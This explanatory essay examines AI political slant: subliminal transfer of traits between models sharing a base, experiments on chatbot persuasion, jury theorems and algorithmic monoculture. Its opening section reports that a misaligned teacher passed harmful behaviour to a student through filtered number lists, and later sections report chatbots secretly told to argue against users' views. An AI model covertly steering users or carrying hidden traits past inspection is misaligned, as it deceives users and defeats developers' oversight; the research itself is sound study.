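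A model can pick up a slant from its training examples even after a careful developer has read them and removed the slanted ones. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

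Models can pass on more serious traits in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers on other subjects. They again collected only numbers from it and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, whereas the original model gave none.

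The effect depends on a shared starting point. It generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, and it didn't occur when the researchers put the numbers in a prompt instead of training on them. A mathematical result helps explain this. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀ and the teacher has moved a small distance to θ₀ + Δ. If the student takes one sufficiently small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights can't move against Δ and normally move partly along it. The student comes to resemble the teacher in general, even on subjects the inputs never mention. Training on the same numbers has no such effect on a model with different starting weights.

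The effect also seems fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traces it to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

Neither study tested political slant, so hidden transfer of political views is possible but has not been shown. It is most plausible when a company trains a new model on the output of an earlier model built on the same base, or when several developers adapt the same open model. Between unrelated models, slant would have to pass mainly through the wording and selection of the text, which a developer can inspect.

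## Do people adopt the slant of an AI they consult?

People who talk with an AI instructed to take one side usually move toward that side, even if it isn't their own. In experiments without such instructions, a model's ordinary lean has had much smaller effects, and in one it had no detectable effect. Results from instructed models are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, such as a councillor asking a chatbot about rubbish collection.

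### Dividing a city budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave people a task much like the councillors' own. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats online and had each talk with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without mentioning that the model might be biased. Each participant did two tasks and sent the model at least three messages in each.

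In the opinion task, participants rated two obscure policies on a seven-point scale, asked the model about them and then rated them again. One policy was a kind that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end by divorce. The other was a kind that liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife protection law. Most participants used the model like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the policy was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion.

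Fisher and colleagues used ordinal logistic regression to compare the slanted models with the neutral one. In this regression, a coefficient β multiplies the odds of a larger shift in one direction by e^β. On the liberal policies, the conservative model roughly quadrupled the odds of a larger conservative shift for both Democrats (β = 1.44) and Republicans (β = 1.42). On the conservative policies, it nearly tripled those odds for Democrats (β = 0.98), while the liberal model cut them by more than half for both Democrats (β = −0.85) and Republicans (β = −0.79).

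The other combinations showed no significant effect. Republicans probably agreed with the conservative policies too strongly to move much further. On the liberal policies, the neutral model also moved both parties to the left, so the liberal model had little room to move them further.

In the budget task, participants played a mayor dividing the city's remaining funds among four departments. They submitted a first plan to the model, discussed its feedback and made a final decision. Nearly half (48%) asked the model for an opinion. The largest changes occurred when the model's slant opposed the participant's party. The table gives the average change in each department's share, in percentage points.

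| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Between their first and final plans, people in each group moved about 8.4% of the money to the other party's priorities, or $840,000 of a $10 million budget. But only two of the four changes in each row differed significantly, at the 5% level, from those seen with the neutral model.

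Of the participants with a slanted model, 54% recognised that it was biased, but it seemed to influence them about as much as it influenced the rest. The groups were small, so Fisher and colleagues could have missed a modest protective effect of recognising the bias.

Fisher and colleagues also report that people who rated their own knowledge of AI above average were less susceptible to the model's slant, and they suggest AI education as a remedy. The evidence for this is weak, since only one of roughly a dozen comparisons was clearly significant, the one for Democrats on the conservative policies. The paper also describes AI knowledge as a control variable, which would show whether knowledgeable people shifted further left or right overall, but not whether a slanted model had less effect on them.

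These effect sizes are not a reliable guide to the effects of slant that a model absorbs from training data, because Fisher and colleagues wrote a strong slant into the prompt and told the model which side to take on specific topics. On the Political Compass Test, the neutral version refused to take a stance on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none. They also measured only immediate effects and used a single model that is now old.

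The experiment is a better guide to how slant works. All three versions of the model used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but they emphasised different things. The conservative model wrote about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal model wrote about a more equitable society. Slant from training data can also appear as a difference in emphasis.

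### A model's own lean

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, compared a model's own lean with a prompted one. They had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 for courses on the history of ethnic minorities. Some people read Wikipedia's account. Others read one of three summaries by GPT-4o, which wrote one with a liberal framing, one with a conservative framing and one without political instructions. All the summaries were factually accurate.

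Readers then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and Shu and colleagues scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
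| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Without a political prompt, GPT-4o's summaries had a small liberal effect on readers' opinions, about half as large as with the liberal prompt. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of a summary written without that prompt would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

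The result is also somewhat fragile. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the uninstructed summaries had no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that there was no effect. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but the liberal framing moved all three groups by about 0.2 points each. The conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives.

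Wikipedia isn't a neutral zero point either. It leans left by Rozado's measure, so GPT-4o's summaries may lean further left than the comparison suggests.

Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, said the effect probably depended on the choice of unfamiliar events (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). He would have expected no effect for the attacks of 11 September 2001, on which many people already have firm views. A rubbish contract is more like the Seattle strike because it is unfamiliar, at least to councillors who have never had to think about one.

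*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) had American voters discuss a policy issue with a model, and detected an effect on their opinions only when the model had been told to argue for one side. Across all conversations, opinions moved an average of 3.5 percentage points toward the model's own position. They moved more than 10 points further when the model had that instruction than when it did not. Without the instruction, the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest shift the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

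Aldahoul and colleagues also placed 41 models on a scale based on American voters' survey answers, and all 41 fell on the Democratic side. But a model that must answer "support" or "oppose" may pick the left-wing option every time and still describe both sides to someone who asks for information. A model's lean on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that it will influence its users.

The earlier *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found more influence. Models that were not instructed to persuade shifted voters toward Joe Biden before the 2024 US election. Biden supporters and neutral voters tended to move further when the model's answers favoured Biden more strongly, while Trump supporters tended to move after subtler answers. These patterns are correlations, and a voter already warming to a candidate may ask questions that draw out more favourable answers.

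### What deliberate persuasion can do

Experiments on deliberate AI persuasion give a rough ceiling for the effect of slant. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults who had talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinions by an estimated 16 points, and by an estimated 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

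Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by supplying information. Models prompted to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply prompted to be persuasive. Moral appeals and storytelling had less effect. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

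When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. In the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was instructed to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. However, the false claims themselves didn't seem to persuade people, since one model that Hackenburg and colleagues told to make up information was no more persuasive than before. Accurate but one-sided facts may therefore be enough to persuade people.

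The same experiments imply that even a single 200-word message written by AI, with no conversation, moved opinions by about 7 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes experiments in three countries in which a short chat also moved potential voters toward the candidate they liked less.

### Why ordinary use has less effect

In all these experiments, researchers choose the subject and pay people to focus on it, which guarantees that a persuasive conversation takes place. Outside the laboratory, someone might use a chatbot for months without mentioning the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be willing to hold long political discussions with an AI in daily life.

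For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Two other groups kept the unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the eight-week trial.

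Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion would make a difference of 1 percentage point and the open conversation would make a difference of 21.

Velez and colleagues had picked basic income, a subject related to work, money and AI, but it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Late in the trial, they added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more opportunities for it to come up. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered an argument about basic income.

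The scarcity of the intended arguments only partly explains why the secret instruction had a smaller effect than the open conversation. The instruction raised the share of people who received at least one of those arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached, which is only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing mention probably has much less effect than a sustained argument.

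Repetition didn't seem to strengthen the effect either. Karell had suggested to Dolan that small effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot, but Velez and colleagues found no clear growth over the weeks. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for arguments received more than twice as many, yet their views didn't shift any further.

The tenfold difference may be an overestimate, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many of the hidden arguments came days or weeks before the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as GPT-4o's did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, between 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations would remain after a month, about four times the effect of hidden persuasion.

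The chatbot's instructions were also deliberately mild. A company that used stronger instructions might persuade more people, but its slant would be easier to detect. Even with mild instructions, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

This is reassuring about a chatbot that slips politics into conversations about other things, but less so about the councillors, who raise the subject themselves because they have to vote on it. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to the councillors' situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either presented social media favourably or weighed its advantages and disadvantages. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

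That slant was deliberate too, but the effect is close to the 0.14 that Shu and colleagues found for GPT-4o's own lean. Since Aldahoul and colleagues found no effect from uninstructed models, a reasonable guess is that a councillor who asks about the contract would shift by between zero and about a sixth of a standard deviation. A shift of that size would rarely change a firm opinion, but it could matter for someone undecided.

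### Keeping an AI's bias

People can also keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI* describes three experiments by the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, each with about 200 people. Participants judged whether "tissue samples", which were images of coloured dots, showed an invented disease. Some saw labels from a supposed AI, which were mostly correct but wrong in a consistent direction when the numbers of dots in each colour were close. After the labels stopped, these participants kept making the same kind of error.

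The task was easy without help, and in one of the experiments 80% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes. As in Fisher and colleagues' experiment, noticing a problem with the AI was not enough to prevent it from influencing people. But the participants were not doctors, and because the disease was invented, they had no experience with it that might have made them doubt the labels.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a bias from people to an AI and then to other people. Glickman and Sharot showed 50 participants groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. The correct answer was "more sad" half the time, but participants chose it 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad"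 65% of the time.

The network amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a model can't find a reliable pattern, it can still improve its score by choosing the majority answer more often. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". The network then answered "more sad" every time.

A new group of 50 people began with almost no bias, choosing "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each set of faces, they answered first, then saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Their first answers, which they couldn't have copied from the network, gradually became more biased, averaging 56.3% "more sad" over the whole session and 61.4% in its last part.

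Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no significant increase in bias. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for participants who disagreed with the AI. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the AI was a person, its bias still spread, but less. The AI's influence therefore seems to depend on both the consistency of its answers and people's beliefs about AI.

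A popular image generator had a similar influence on social judgments. When Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32.4% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38.2% of the time afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no increase.

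People can learn good judgment from an AI in the same way. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one had, but both had influenced them equally.

These experiments are good evidence that people can absorb a bias without realising it, but weaker evidence that they keep it for long. In the faces task, participants saw the network's answers throughout, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effects last. They also did not test whether the bias spreads across society through later training data. People have fewer loyalties about dots and faces than about politics, so a political slant might be harder to absorb in this way.

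### When a partisan assistant helps

A slanted assistant can improve a person's judgment. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* describes randomised trials in which 2,500 participants evaluated information with help from versions of GPT-4o with different political leanings. Compared with neutral assistants, partisan ones made participants more engaged, improved their performance and reduced bias in their evaluations. The benefits were larger when participants encountered opposing views.

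The proposed explanation is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without much thought. People have little reason to question an assistant that seems neutral, but they may think more carefully when it argues for a side.

This doesn't contradict Fisher and colleagues, who measured whether people moved toward the model's side, not how well they evaluated information. A councillor might get better at spotting a weak report and still move money to veterans' services because the assistant kept mentioning them. The budget task also had no correct answer, so a shift in spending can't count as an improvement or a mistake.

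However, participants trusted the partisan assistants less and gave the neutral ones more credit than they deserved. This mismatch disappeared when participants used two assistants whose biases lay on either side of their own views. If people outside the trials react the same way, they will tend to prefer an assistant that seems neutral and be least careful with a model whose lean they can't see.

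## Why does a shared error harm a group more than private errors?

A group can outvote or average out a mistake that few of its members make, but not one that most of them share. Consulting the same AI can therefore make each member more accurate but the group less accurate. This applies only to questions with a right answer.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied groups that choose between two options by majority vote. He assumed that each member has the same probability of picking the correct option, greater than one half, and that members are independent, so learning whether one is right doesn't change the probability that the others are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that, under these assumptions, larger groups are right more often than smaller ones, and the probability of a correct majority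 approaches 100% as the group grows.

In a group of *N* members, the probability that exactly *k* are right is C(*N*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *k*), where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *N*. Adding this up for every *k* above *N*/2 gives the probability of a correct majority. Suppose three members are each right 65% of the time. All three are right in 27.5% of cases and exactly two in 44.4%, so the majority is right about 72% of the time. With nine such members, the majority is right 83% of the time.

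The theorem gives absurd results for very large groups. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 voters are each right only 51% of the time, the chance of a wrong majority is less than one in seven billion. Real electorates are not that reliable, and they blame the theorem's assumption of independence for the discrepancy.

### Common causes

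Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because the same things influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even noise or heat in the room. If one voter is wrong, their shared evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the other voters are more likely to be wrong.

Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and forbids them to communicate. If they all rely on figures that make the banks look healthier than they are, most of them will give the same wrong answer. Asking more economists who rely on the same figures won't help.

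The political scientist Krishna Ladha had already relaxed the assumption that votes are independent. In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1991), Ladha found that very large groups still approach certainty of deciding correctly if the average correlation between votes is small enough. *Information Pooling Through Majority-Rule Voting* (1991) gave conditions under which majorities do better the less their votes correlate.

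Dietrich and Spiekermann modeled the source of the correlation between votes. They treat votes as independent only once all the common causes are fixed. They call those causes and the correct answer, taken together, the "problem". Each voter is right more than half the time on an easy problem, but less than half the time on a difficult one, where the evidence misleads people.

In one example, half of all problems are easy, and voters are right on 99% of the easy ones and 49% of the difficult ones. A single voter is right 74% of the time. A very large group is almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the difficult ones, so it is right only about 50% of the time. The group does worse than a single voter because majority voting turns a slight tendency toward the wrong answer on difficult problems into a near-certainty.

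Dietrich and Spiekermann also prove that larger groups do better than smaller ones if voters are more often competent than incompetent, in a sense that rules out the example above. But as the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy. If 80% are easy, adding voters can't raise accuracy above 80%.

### What correlated judges are worth

The same limit appears when a group averages estimates instead of voting. Suppose *N* judges each estimate a number, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors contains *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

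Variance of the average = (σ²/*N*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

With independent judges, *r* is zero and the variance is σ²/*N*. The effective number of members is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable:

Effective number = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

Ten judges with *r* = 0.68 have an effective number of 10/7.12, or about 1.4. A hundred such judges have an effective number of only about 1.5. As Aksu (2026) points out in *Odds Law*, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many judges there are. Even a correlation of 0.1 limits any group to the equivalent of ten independent judges. The correlation between the errors of real AI models has to be measured.

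The formula is only a rough guide for majority votes. Kaniovski (2008) proved one theorem in which positive correlation makes a jury less accurate, but also found a family of cases in which it makes no difference. Two groups can have the same *r* and the same individual accuracy but different chances of a correct majority, because *r* describes only pairs of votes, not how often five or six members are wrong together.

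### Nine voters and one AI

Jury theorists often model shared influence with an "opinion leader", who doesn't vote but whom each voter follows with some probability. An AI that every member consults fits this role. Grofman, Owen and Feld included the probability of following the leader in their notation in *13 theorems in search of truth*, and Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) analysed the case in detail in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*.

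In the group of nine, each member is right 65% of the time, and the majority is right 83% of the time. An AI that is right 75% of the time is more accurate than any single member. If each member follows this same AI with probability one half and otherwise uses their own judgment, each member's accuracy rises to 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 65% = 70%.

The group's accuracy depends on whether the AI is right:

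- If the AI is right, each member is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 82.5%, and the majority is right 98.9% of the time.
- If the AI is wrong, each member is right with probability 0.5 × 0.65 = 32.5%, and the majority is right only 13.2% of the time.

Overall, the majority is right with probability 0.75 × 98.9% + 0.25 × 13.2%, or about 77.5%. Each member's accuracy has risen by five points, but the group's has fallen by about 5.3 points, from 82.8%.

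If nine members were each right 70% of the time and made their errors independently, the gain in individual accuracy would have raised the accuracy of their majority from 83% to 90%. Because all the members get that gain from the same AI, the group's accuracy falls to 77% instead. The AI would have to be right about 81% of the time to keep the group at 83%.

The effective number of independent members gives a similar estimate of the group's accuracy. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if voters follow an equally accurate leader with probability π, the correlation between their votes is π². With π = 0.5, the correlation would be 0.25, but the AI here is somewhat more accurate than the members, which lowers the correlation to about 0.22 and makes the effective number about 3.2. Three independent members who are each right 70% of the time would reach a correct majority 78% of the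 time, close to the group's actual 77%.

The effect of the AI depends on the size of the group.

| Members | Majority right without the AI | Majority right with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 70% |
| 3 | 72% | 75% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 76.9% |
| 7 | 80% | 77% |
| 9 | 83% | 77% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 75% |

Groups of up to five members do better with the AI, because they are too small to correct many of their own errors. The seven councillors would do slightly worse if they all used it this way. With the AI, accuracy peaks at nine members and then falls slowly toward 75%, the AI's own accuracy. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's terms, the AI has made 75% of the problems easy and 25% difficult.

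A shared AI also makes agreement less informative. Without it, all nine members agree on about 2% of questions, and they are wrong on 0.4% of those. With the AI, they agree on 14% of questions and are wrong on about 5% of those. A chair who treated each unanimous vote as near-proof would therefore be wrong more than ten times as often per unanimous vote with the AI as without it.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) finds the same problem when one person consults several AI systems. It simulates 14 advisers that are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. When the hidden variables that determine whether each adviser is right have a correlation of 0.2, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and at a correlation of 0.5 it happens about once in 67.

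But a shared influence does not always limit a group. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that the presence of opinion leaders does not by itself determine whether votes are independent. How often people follow the leader also matters. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, prove that a large group can still come close to certainty of choosing correctly if its members follow the leader with a probability below Δ*p*/(Δ*p* + 1). Δ*p* is the probability that a member judging alone favours the correct option, minus the probability that they favour the wrong one. In the example it is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, so the threshold is about 0.23.

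If members follow a wrong AI one time in five, each is right 0.8 × 0.65 = 52% of the time. That is above one half, so a large enough group will overrule the AI. If they follow it half the time, each is right only 32.5% of the time, and a larger group is more likely to be wrong. If nine members each follow the AI one time in five, the group's accuracy is 83%, about the same as without the AI.

The model leaves out discussion and assumes members follow the AI at random. A real councillor might follow it mainly when unsure, which would do less damage. One who spotted its error could also warn the others before the vote. But people might trust the AI most on unfamiliar subjects, where they are least able to notice its errors. The 77% result therefore shows that better individual judgment can produce worse group decisions, but it doesn't predict how much worse a real committee's decisions would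 be.

### Why more members can't remove a bias

In the voting example, the AI is sometimes wrong, but a slanted AI may err in the same direction every time. Suppose 25 people estimate how much a contract would save, and their errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The typical error of their average is 10/√25 = 2.0.

Each person then gives a weight of 0.4 to an AI whose estimate is always 5 too high, and 0.6 to their own estimate. The spread of their private errors shrinks to 0.6 × 10 = 6, but everyone takes on an upward bias of 0.4 × 5 = 2. A member's typical error (root mean squared error) falls from 10 to √(6² + 2²) = 6.3. For the group, the private part shrinks to 6/√25 = 1.2 but the bias stays at 2, so the typical error rises from 2.0 to √(1.2² + 2²) = 2.3.

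Adding members would reduce only the private part of the error. For a group of *N* people, the mean squared error is 100/*N* without the AI and 36/*N* + 4 with it. A group of a thousand would have a typical error of about 0.3 without the AI and just over 2 with it.

The effective number does not reflect this kind of bias. Each member's estimate still varies independently around its new, higher centre, so the correlation is zero and the effective number remains 25. If the AI were instead 5 too high on half of all questions and 5 too low on the other half, the group's typical error would still be 2.3, but the members' errors across many questions would have a correlation of 0.1 and the effective number would be 7.4. A test that measures only correlation may therefore miss a slant that is always in the same direction.

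The social scientist Scott Page describes the same trade-off in terms of diversity. In Page's diversity prediction theorem, a group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is the average squared distance of their estimates from the group's average:

(*c* − θ)² = average of (*s*ᵢ − θ)² − average of (*s*ᵢ − *c*)²

Here θ is the true value, *s*ᵢ is one member's estimate and *c* is the average estimate. The formula follows from writing *s*ᵢ − θ as (*s*ᵢ − *c*) + (*c* − θ), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term disappears because the differences *s*ᵢ − *c* add up to zero.

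For example, suppose the true saving is $1 million and three councillors estimate $0.4 million, $1 million and $2.2 million. Their average is $1.2 million. The average squared error is 0.60 and the diversity is 0.56. The difference is 0.04, which is the square of the group's $0.2 million error.

Among the 25 people, the AI lowers the expected average squared error by 60, from 100 to 40. But it also lowers diversity by 61.4, from 96 to 34.6, so the group's squared error rises from 4 to 5.4.

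*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that more diversity guarantees a better group estimate only if the average error stays the same, and that adding diversity often increases that error. For example, a councillor who guesses wildly adds diversity but doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. Page's argument in *Making the Difference* that diversity matters as much as accuracy when people make predictions can therefore be misleading. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) likewise objects that ability and diversity don't play symmetric roles. The Diversity Prediction Theorem is still useful for checking whether a shared adviser reduces individual errors by more than it reduces diversity.

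### When a shared adviser helps

A small group gains more from a shared adviser because its members' private errors don't cancel out well. In the estimation example, the AI improves the group's estimate if the group has fewer than 16 people. At 16, the mean squared error is 6.25 with or without the AI. A committee of seven would reduce its typical error from 3.8 to 3.0 by using the AI, even though the AI is always 5 too high.

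An AI that is much more accurate than the members can also help. If the AI in the voting example were right 90% of the time, the majority of nine would be right about 90% of the time, up from 83%. A larger group needs a more accurate AI, since it already makes fewer errors without one. For 101 members who follow the AI half the time, the AI would have to be right 99.9% of the time to keep the majority as accurate as it was without the AI.

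People who already share errors have less independence to lose. Suppose the 25 people all read the same local newspaper and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Without the AI, the typical error of their average is 5.7, instead of 2.0 with independent errors. Giving the AI a weight of 0.4 reduces it to 4.0, because the AI's constant bias adds less error than is removed by reducing the newspaper's influence.

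This assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the newspaper's. If the model learned from that newspaper, or from many pages that copied it, it might repeat the same mistake. The councillors would then think they had checked the newspaper against another source, when both claims came from the newspaper.

### Many decisions, one model

Unlike the councillors, a hundred cities that each decide on their own contract cannot outvote each other. Suppose each city relies on a different adviser who is wrong 25% of the time. If the advisers' errors are independent, about 25 cities will make the wrong decision. If all the cities follow a single AI with the same error rate on the same question, there is a 75% chance that they all get it right and a 25% chance that they all get it wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but sharing an AI makes it far more likely that every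 city is wrong at once.

Researchers call this reliance on one model "monoculture", after the practice of planting a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a more accurate model does not always improve decisions on average, even when nothing unexpected happens.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The algorithm ranks the candidates more accurately than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

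Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. The evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. In the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use, the average values of the hires are as follows.

| | Value to firm A | Value to firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use human evaluators | 62.1 | 62.1 |
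| Only A uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.4 |
| Both use the algorithm | 61.8 | 61.8 |

Firm A gains by adopting the algorithm. Firm B then does better by adopting it too, getting 61.8 rather than 61.4. But both firms end up with less than the 62.1 they had at the start, and neither can do better by switching back alone.

When both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would get a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates, including some that the algorithm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that needs to hire two people and can either hire the top two from one meeting or hire one and meet again to re-rank the rest. In many standard models of ranking, meeting again gives a better second hire.

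The loss in this example is only about half a percent, but it can be much bigger in a larger market. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models many firms and applicants, with applicants also choosing among firms. If the firms evaluate applicants independently and extreme errors are rare enough, almost all the jobs go to the strongest applicants, even though each firm's evaluations are unreliable. With a shared algorithm, one bad score can keep a strong applicant out of every firm.

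Applicants are still better off on average under monoculture in Peng and Garg's model. An applicant with a high score gets offers from every firm and can take the job they like most, whereas when firms evaluate applicants independently, people often get an offer only from a firm they like less. Contrary to the common view, a shared algorithm doesn't shut more people out in this model, because the number of jobs is fixed. It does change who is shut out, and some strong applicants face a higher risk of getting no job.

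Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, put a limit on the harm to firms. When each firm chooses its own source of advice out of self-interest, the firms together still achieve at least half the best total value they could have achieved, however many firms and sources there are. They describe this as reassuring, although a loss of up to half would still be serious.

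The limit assumes, roughly, that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A slanted model may violate this assumption. A model that makes only random errors can satisfy it, but one that routinely ranks people with certain political views below less able candidates does not. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the possible loss grows as violations become more severe, and that it has no upper limit if the violations are unrestricted. Peng and Garg also note that their results don't address the concern that monoculture could spread a bias throughout a market.

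## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Different AI models give the same wrong answer far more often than they would by guessing at random, and copies of a single model do so even more often. If the seven councillors each consulted a different chatbot instead of sharing one, they would get more varied advice, but the seven chatbots might be worth only about as much as two independent advisers. This estimate comes from tests on exam questions, numerical estimates and common misconceptions, which are a poor guide to how models answer political questions. Some of the agreement is also due to the questions themselves rather than to similarities between the models.

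### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards that record many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. They ignored correct answers because two good models will agree on most of those.

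| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rates differ because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, while HELM's have four.

Models agreed more often when they had a common origin or were more accurate. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to two models' rate of agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers.

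Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, so someone who consulted both on those questions would almost never have seen them disagree. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information connecting the two models.

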